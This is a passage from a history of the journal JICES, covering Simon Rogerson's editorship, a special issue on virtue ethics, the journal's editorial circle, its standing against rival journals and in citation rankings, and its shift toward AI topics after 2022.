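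The first issue did not appear until September 2021. AoIR's ethics group was finishing the third version of its guidelines for internet research, so Ess postponed the project until the 2020 conference. He and aline shakti franzke, who had co-chaired the work on the guidelines, organised two panels there, and five contributors turned their talks into papers for review. Rogerson suggested adding a sixth paper, by Nesibe Kantar and Bynum, which the issue also includes.

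Kantar and Bynum's paper opens the issue. They based a global ethics for digital technology on human flourishing, drawing on Aristotle and on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. They were working in virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person acting. The next two papers cast doubt on that tradition. Bastiaan Vanacker cited experiments suggesting that people's behaviour depends less on stable character than on their situation. He preferred to compare new cases with settled ones, but recognised that this was hard in research ethics because review boards meet in private and few researchers volunteer accounts of their own bad practice. Morten Bay raised four objections to Confucian versions of virtue ethics. One was that companies and states make most of the important decisions about technology, so cultivating individual virtue is not enough. He also pointed out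 that a tradition of deference to superiors would have discouraged the Google employees who forced the company to drop AI work for the American military.

Kwok and Chan argued that a democratic state may collect and use big data for the public good if it is transparent and accountable, treats people fairly, and has democratic authority to do so. They thought leaving this to companies would be worse, because companies have no reason to share useful data, such as live traffic information, unless doing so is profitable.

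The last two papers are about research itself. Katja Kaufmann and colleagues had used augmented reality and eye-tracking equipment in two Austrian parks. Their ethics committee approved the project beforehand but planned no guidance for afterwards, when unexpected problems came up. Ylva Hård af Segerstad, who had lost a daughter, studied a closed Facebook group for bereaved parents that she belonged to. She decided not to collect the group's posts automatically. Keeping her distance as a researcher sometimes cut her off from support she needed. She also found that the usual duty to anonymize participants could conflict with their wish to have their stories told.

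The collaboration widened the journal's circle of contributors, but Rogerson's longest-standing collaborator in the field co-wrote the one paper that didn't come from the conference panels. Ess thought the paper was a wise addition, and the two critical papers can be read as replies to it. Its inclusion also shows that Rogerson, as chief editor, could shape even an issue that other people were editing.

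### Rogerson's own papers and his circle

At least fifteen pieces published in JICES between 2002 and 2021 carry Rogerson's name. Six are longer pieces, and the other nine are editorials, introductions or other short items, including the two in the early supplements and a one-page introduction to a 2017 special issue on Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance.

| Year | Subject | Pages | Co-authors |
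|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Cultural homogenisation | 6 | Fairweather |
| 2006 | Online government services | 8 | Fairweather |
| 2011 | DIODE | 16 | Four |
| 2015 | The future of the field | 15 | None |
| 2019 | Information systems ethics | 11 | Three |
| 2021 | The journal's own record | 8 | None |

In their 2006 paper, which PhilPeople summarises, Fairweather and Rogerson argued that citizens have to deal with the government, whereas customers who dislike an online shop can go elsewhere. They concluded that the state has an obligation to set an example and should design its online services so that everyone can use them.

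Rogerson published a modest six papers in nineteen volumes. In the nine years covered by the earlier table, he wrote or co-wrote four of 220 papers, so he was clearly not using the journal to publish his own research. A contents list doesn't show who reviewed his papers, which matters most for the two he wrote alone, since both judge the field or the journal.

Rogerson's circle influenced the journal's contents more than his own writing did. Of the 29 people who wrote for the journal in 2003, five wrote again for the ETHICOMP issue of 2015: Rogerson, Weckert, Al-Saggaf, Burmeister and Nancy Pouloudi. Antonio Marturano and Marty Wolf, who also wrote for it in 2003, later edited special issues. Mike Healy, who wrote the editorial for the second issue of 2021, is very probably the M. Healy whose doctorate Rogerson lists among those he supervised.

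A new journal in a small field could hardly have survived without such people. The danger is that authors, guest editors and reviewers come to share the same assumptions, and criticism from inside, like that in the ETHICOMP issue, only partly makes up for this. But people outside the circle also published in the journal. Most of the authors in the ordinary issues of 2021 do not appear in any of the earlier lists, and the places they wrote about included Oman, Nigeria and Libya.

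Guest editors who published in their own issues were a more direct problem for independence. Pedro Isaías, Tomayess Issa and Piet Kommers edited an issue in 2018 and another in 2020. Two of the five papers in the first and two of the seven in the second had one of them as an author. This is common in academic publishing, and a journal can deal with it by having someone else handle the reviews. Finding out whether JICES did so would require checking its editorial files.

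## Where does the journal stand among others in its field?

Researchers cite JICES fairly often, but it is not the best-known journal in computer and information ethics. *Ethics and Information Technology*, which is four years older and closer to philosophy, gets more citations per paper. Three other publications covered similar topics in Rogerson's time, and he co-edited one of them.

| Journal | Started | Community | Leaning | Access |
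|---|---|---|---|---|
| JICES | 2003 | CCSR and ETHICOMP | Interdisciplinary, with an interest in practice | Mostly subscription |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 1999 | Philosophers of computing | Moral philosophy | Subscription, some papers free |
| International Review of Information Ethics | 2004 | International Center for Information Ethics | Information ethics across cultures | Free online |
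| Computers and Society | Probably early 1970s | ACM's special interest group | The computing profession | Latest issue free online |
| The ETHICOMP Journal | 2004 (Rogerson co-edited it until 2013) | ETHICOMP | Similar to the conference | Probably free online |

### The neighbouring journals

Rogerson joined the board of *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1998, a year before its first issue, so he had seen another specialist journal start up before he founded his own. Philosophers also helped JICES, including Mark Coeckelbergh, who announced in a 2016 post on his website, *Member of Editorial Advis. Board*, that he had joined its advisory board. The two journals competed for papers but drew on many of the same people.

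Their contents differ more. The first issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*'s volume 26 (2024), as listed by dblp, includes a paper on whether machine learning can make naturalism about health "truly naturalistic" and another on the norms of virtual worlds, neither of which would be typical of JICES. A third paper, on how to teach responsible AI at universities, would have suited either journal.

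The journal closest to JICES in its stated aims was the *International Journal of Information Ethics*, now the *International Review of Information Ethics* (IRIE). In its founding editorial, *On IJIE*, Capurro, Hausmanninger and Weil (2004) promised an interdisciplinary journal that would matter to practitioners as well as theoreticians and was "not primarily a philosophical journal". Rogerson could have agreed with most of this. However, they also said that the journal was not devoted to professional ethics in particular, the field where Rogerson had started. They preferred critical work on changing norms, structures of power and the myths people tell about information.

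IRIE has been free online from the start. It accepted papers in English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese because many members of the network behind it worked in those languages. JICES publishes in English, and Emerald Publishing lists its access as "hybrid", meaning libraries subscribe and an author can pay to make a single paper free. Only 4.46% of its papers are made free this way, according to LetPub's *Journal of Information Communication & Ethics in Society*, a statistics page from a company that sells editing services to researchers. The low share is awkward for a journal that has published so much on unequal access, although authors can often post their accepted manuscripts in a university repository.

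IRIE was free to read, but it did not have a wide range of authors at first. Its editors wrote three of the five papers in the first issue, and a fourth was about chief editor Rafael Capurro's approach. Rogerson co-wrote only one of the 18 papers in JICES's first year. Both journals depended on their founders for a long time. Capurro and his colleagues ran IRIE for 15 years before it relaunched at the University of Alberta in 2019.

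*ACM Computers & Society* is published by SIGCAS, the ACM's special interest group on computers and society, which gave Rogerson its award in 2005. Anyone can read the latest issue, Volume 53, Number 2 (Winter 2025), on the group's website, and the volume number suggests that the publication began in the early 1970s. It has no peer review, so it was hardly a rival to JICES for academics who needed refereed papers for a job or promotion, but working programmers probably found it easier to publish there. JICES uses double-anonymous review, in which authors and reviewers do not know one another's names, and a practitioner has to write something close to an academic paper to pass.

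Rogerson co-edited *The ETHICOMP Journal* until 2013, the year in which, by most accounts, he also stepped down as co-director of the ETHICOMP conference. The most likely explanation is that he held the editorship because he co-directed the conference. He remained editor of JICES, which published the conference's anniversary issue in 2015, and by 2021 Ess was describing the ETHICOMP conferences as "affiliated" with JICES.

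### Does the character of the conference carry over?

In that anniversary issue, Stahl and Ess compared ETHICOMP with two sister conferences. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) held its first stand-alone conference in 1986. It grew out of work on logic and teaching logic by computer, and later took in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and social robots. INSEIT, the society for ethics and information technology, sponsors CEPE, which is closer to ETHICOMP because both concentrate on ethics. Stahl and Ess saw the difference in who takes part, since INSEIT mainly brings together philosophers and computer scientists from universities, while ETHICOMP also makes a point of including people who design and maintain systems for a living.

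They expanded CEPE as "Computer Ethics: Professional Enquiry". The P actually stands for "Philosophical", which suits their contrast much better.

Stahl and Ess acknowledged in a note that chairing ETHICOMP had shaped their views. They knew the conference well, but they were also writing to mark its anniversary. They reported more than 90 submissions for 2015 but not how many came from outside universities, which they needed to support their argument. They also wrote that all the papers in the issue focused on the computing professions, but by their own summaries, one was about linking human brains directly and another traced the field through science fiction. Their caution about results is more convincing, since they left it "open to debate" how much practical change the community had achieved and said many people attended all three conferences.

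The contrast between the conferences only partly applies to the journals. *Ethics and Information Technology* is more philosophical than JICES, much as CEPE is more philosophical than ETHICOMP, and JICES has published more surveys, case studies and practical methods. But it is harder for a journal to include practitioners. A conference can invite an engineer to give a talk and argue with philosophers, while a refereed subscription journal mostly reaches people with a university library, most of whom are academics. JICES could publish work about practice, such as the DIODE checklist, more easily than it could bring in practitioners as authors or readers.

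### Citations and rankings

*The history of digital ethics* (2025) names four specialised journals that marked the growth of the field: *Ethics and Information Technology*, *Philosophy & Technology*, which began in 2010, and *Science and Engineering Ethics* and the *Journal of Information Ethics*, both from the 1990s. It leaves out both JICES and IRIE. This suggests that JICES is not among the first journals a philosopher of the field thinks of, though one sentence in a short history is not much evidence.

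The citation figures look better. CiteScore is the average number of citations that a journal's papers from a four-year period received during that period. LetPub lists a CiteScore of 6.9 for both JICES and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and 10.6 for *Ethics and Information Technology*. LetPub does not date the JICES figure, but the page is from 2026, so most or all of the papers counted were published after Rogerson's time as editor.

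The same 6.9 produces very different rankings, depending on which journals Scopus, the database behind CiteScore, compares it with:

| Scopus category | Rank | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14th of 891 | Top 2% |
| Sociology and political science | 99th of 1,530 | Top 7% |
| Communication | 51st of 541 | Top 10% |
| Computer networks and communications | 126th of 568 | Top 23% |

Philosophers tend to cite many books and few recent articles, so the average philosophy journal has a low CiteScore. Researchers in computing, education and management cite one another's recent papers much more. Researchers in all three fields can cite a JICES survey of how lecturers use ChatGPT, and Scopus counts those citations when it ranks JICES against philosophy journals. The journal's high rank in philosophy therefore probably owes a good deal to papers that are not philosophy.

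Comparing JICES with other ethics journals is fairer. In the ethics category of Web of Science, a rival database, LetPub lists JICES as 15th of 78 by impact factor, which is based on citations to the previous two years' papers. It is 19th by an indicator that adjusts for differences in citation rates between fields. By either measure, it is a good journal in its category but not near the very top.

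The best evidence for Rogerson's own years is the journal's Article Influence score for 2021, which the Jagiellonian University's page *Journal of Information Communication & Ethics in Society* gives as 0.33. This measure follows a journal's papers for five years and gives more weight to citations from influential journals. The 2021 score covers papers from 2016 to 2020, all published under Rogerson. The average across all fields is 1, so these papers had about a third of the average influence. But that average includes medicine and the natural sciences, where researchers cite far more, so the score is not as poor as it seems.

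By 2024 the score had risen to 0.545. Some of the credit belongs to Rogerson rather than his successors, since he was still editor for three of the five years the score covers (2019 to 2023).

Official lists can rate the journal differently. Poland's ministry, which uses journal points to evaluate universities, gave JICES 40 out of a possible 200 points every year from 2019 to 2025. A paper there therefore earns a researcher in Poland modest credit, while it earns full credit at a university that rewards publication in the top quarter of any Scopus category. Such rewards may be one reason why submissions now come from so many countries. None of these measures show whether a software team changed its plans after reading a paper, which is the kind of effect Rogerson cared about most.

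### JICES since 2022

Emerald Publishing still listed Winter as editor when the latest issue was the first of 2024. A year later the editor was Antonio Marturano, who had written for JICES in its first year. According to *Antonio Marturano CV*, he lectures in philosophical anthropology at the University of Rome Tor Vergata and had founded and edited another journal, *Leadership & The Humanities*. If Winter did take over at the start of 2022, she edited JICES for about three years.

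The journal still has broad aims. When the HSE Institute of Education announced Diana Koroleva's appointment as associate editor, it described the journal as a place for different types of research on how digital technology is changing society. Koroleva was struck by the constant flow of submissions and named AI-generated text as a major challenge for editors. JICES allows authors to use AI if they use it responsibly and disclose it.

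AI has also become the journal's largest subject. dblp's *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society, Volume 23* lists 16 papers in the first two issues of 2025. Seven have AI or ChatGPT in the title, and an eighth is about recommender systems. From 2018 to 2021, about one title in eight concerned AI, robots or algorithms. Two issues are a small sample, but the increase is large enough to take seriously.

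In four of those seven papers, academics study their own workplace: lecturers using ChatGPT, standards for students, AI in social science and AI in peer review. The other three deal with credit scoring in banks, students' views of robotics, and whether developers may train AI on texts people have put online. The interest in academic work has continued into 2026 with *Guarding truth in an AI world* (Mubarak, 2026), which proposes principles for using AI without damaging the integrity of research.

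The rest of the 2025 volume is as varied as anything Rogerson published. It includes studies of young people's use of Facebook in refugee camps and of how Indonesian local television survives foreign competition. researchr also lists a third-issue paper on Facebook and hostility between ethnic groups in Afghanistan. This breadth has a drawback, since a paper on what makes online shoppers buy green products would fit better in a marketing journal.

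ETHICOMP has moved in the same direction. For the 2025 conference in Lisbon, RankDBLP lists several papers on AI in higher education and one on the harms of smart homes. Anne Gerdes, who wrote about robots for JICES in 2015, co-wrote another of the listed papers, arguing against the feasibility of AI consciousness.

JICES now has competitors that did not exist for most of Rogerson's editorship. One is the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, whose first editors were Marina Jirotka of Oxford and Bernd Stahl of De Montfort, Rogerson's own university. Stahl had written for JICES for years. The new journal grew out of one belonging to a British research project on responsible innovation in ICT, according to Klein College of Media and Communication's *Assistant professor Andrew Iliadis joins editorial board Journal Responsible Technology* (2020).

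The more direct competitor for papers on AI is *AI and Ethics*, which reached its fifth volume in 2025. It is meant to help practitioners, policy makers and the public, as well as academics, consider how AI may affect their lives, so its intended readers are much the same as Rogerson's were. The first issue in dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 5* includes papers on recalling faulty AI systems and on building ethics into the development of health apps. JICES would once have been an obvious place to publish both. It has the advantage over such a specialised journal of also publishing work on the many ethical problems of computing that have little to do with AI, but those papers are now a shrinking share of its output.
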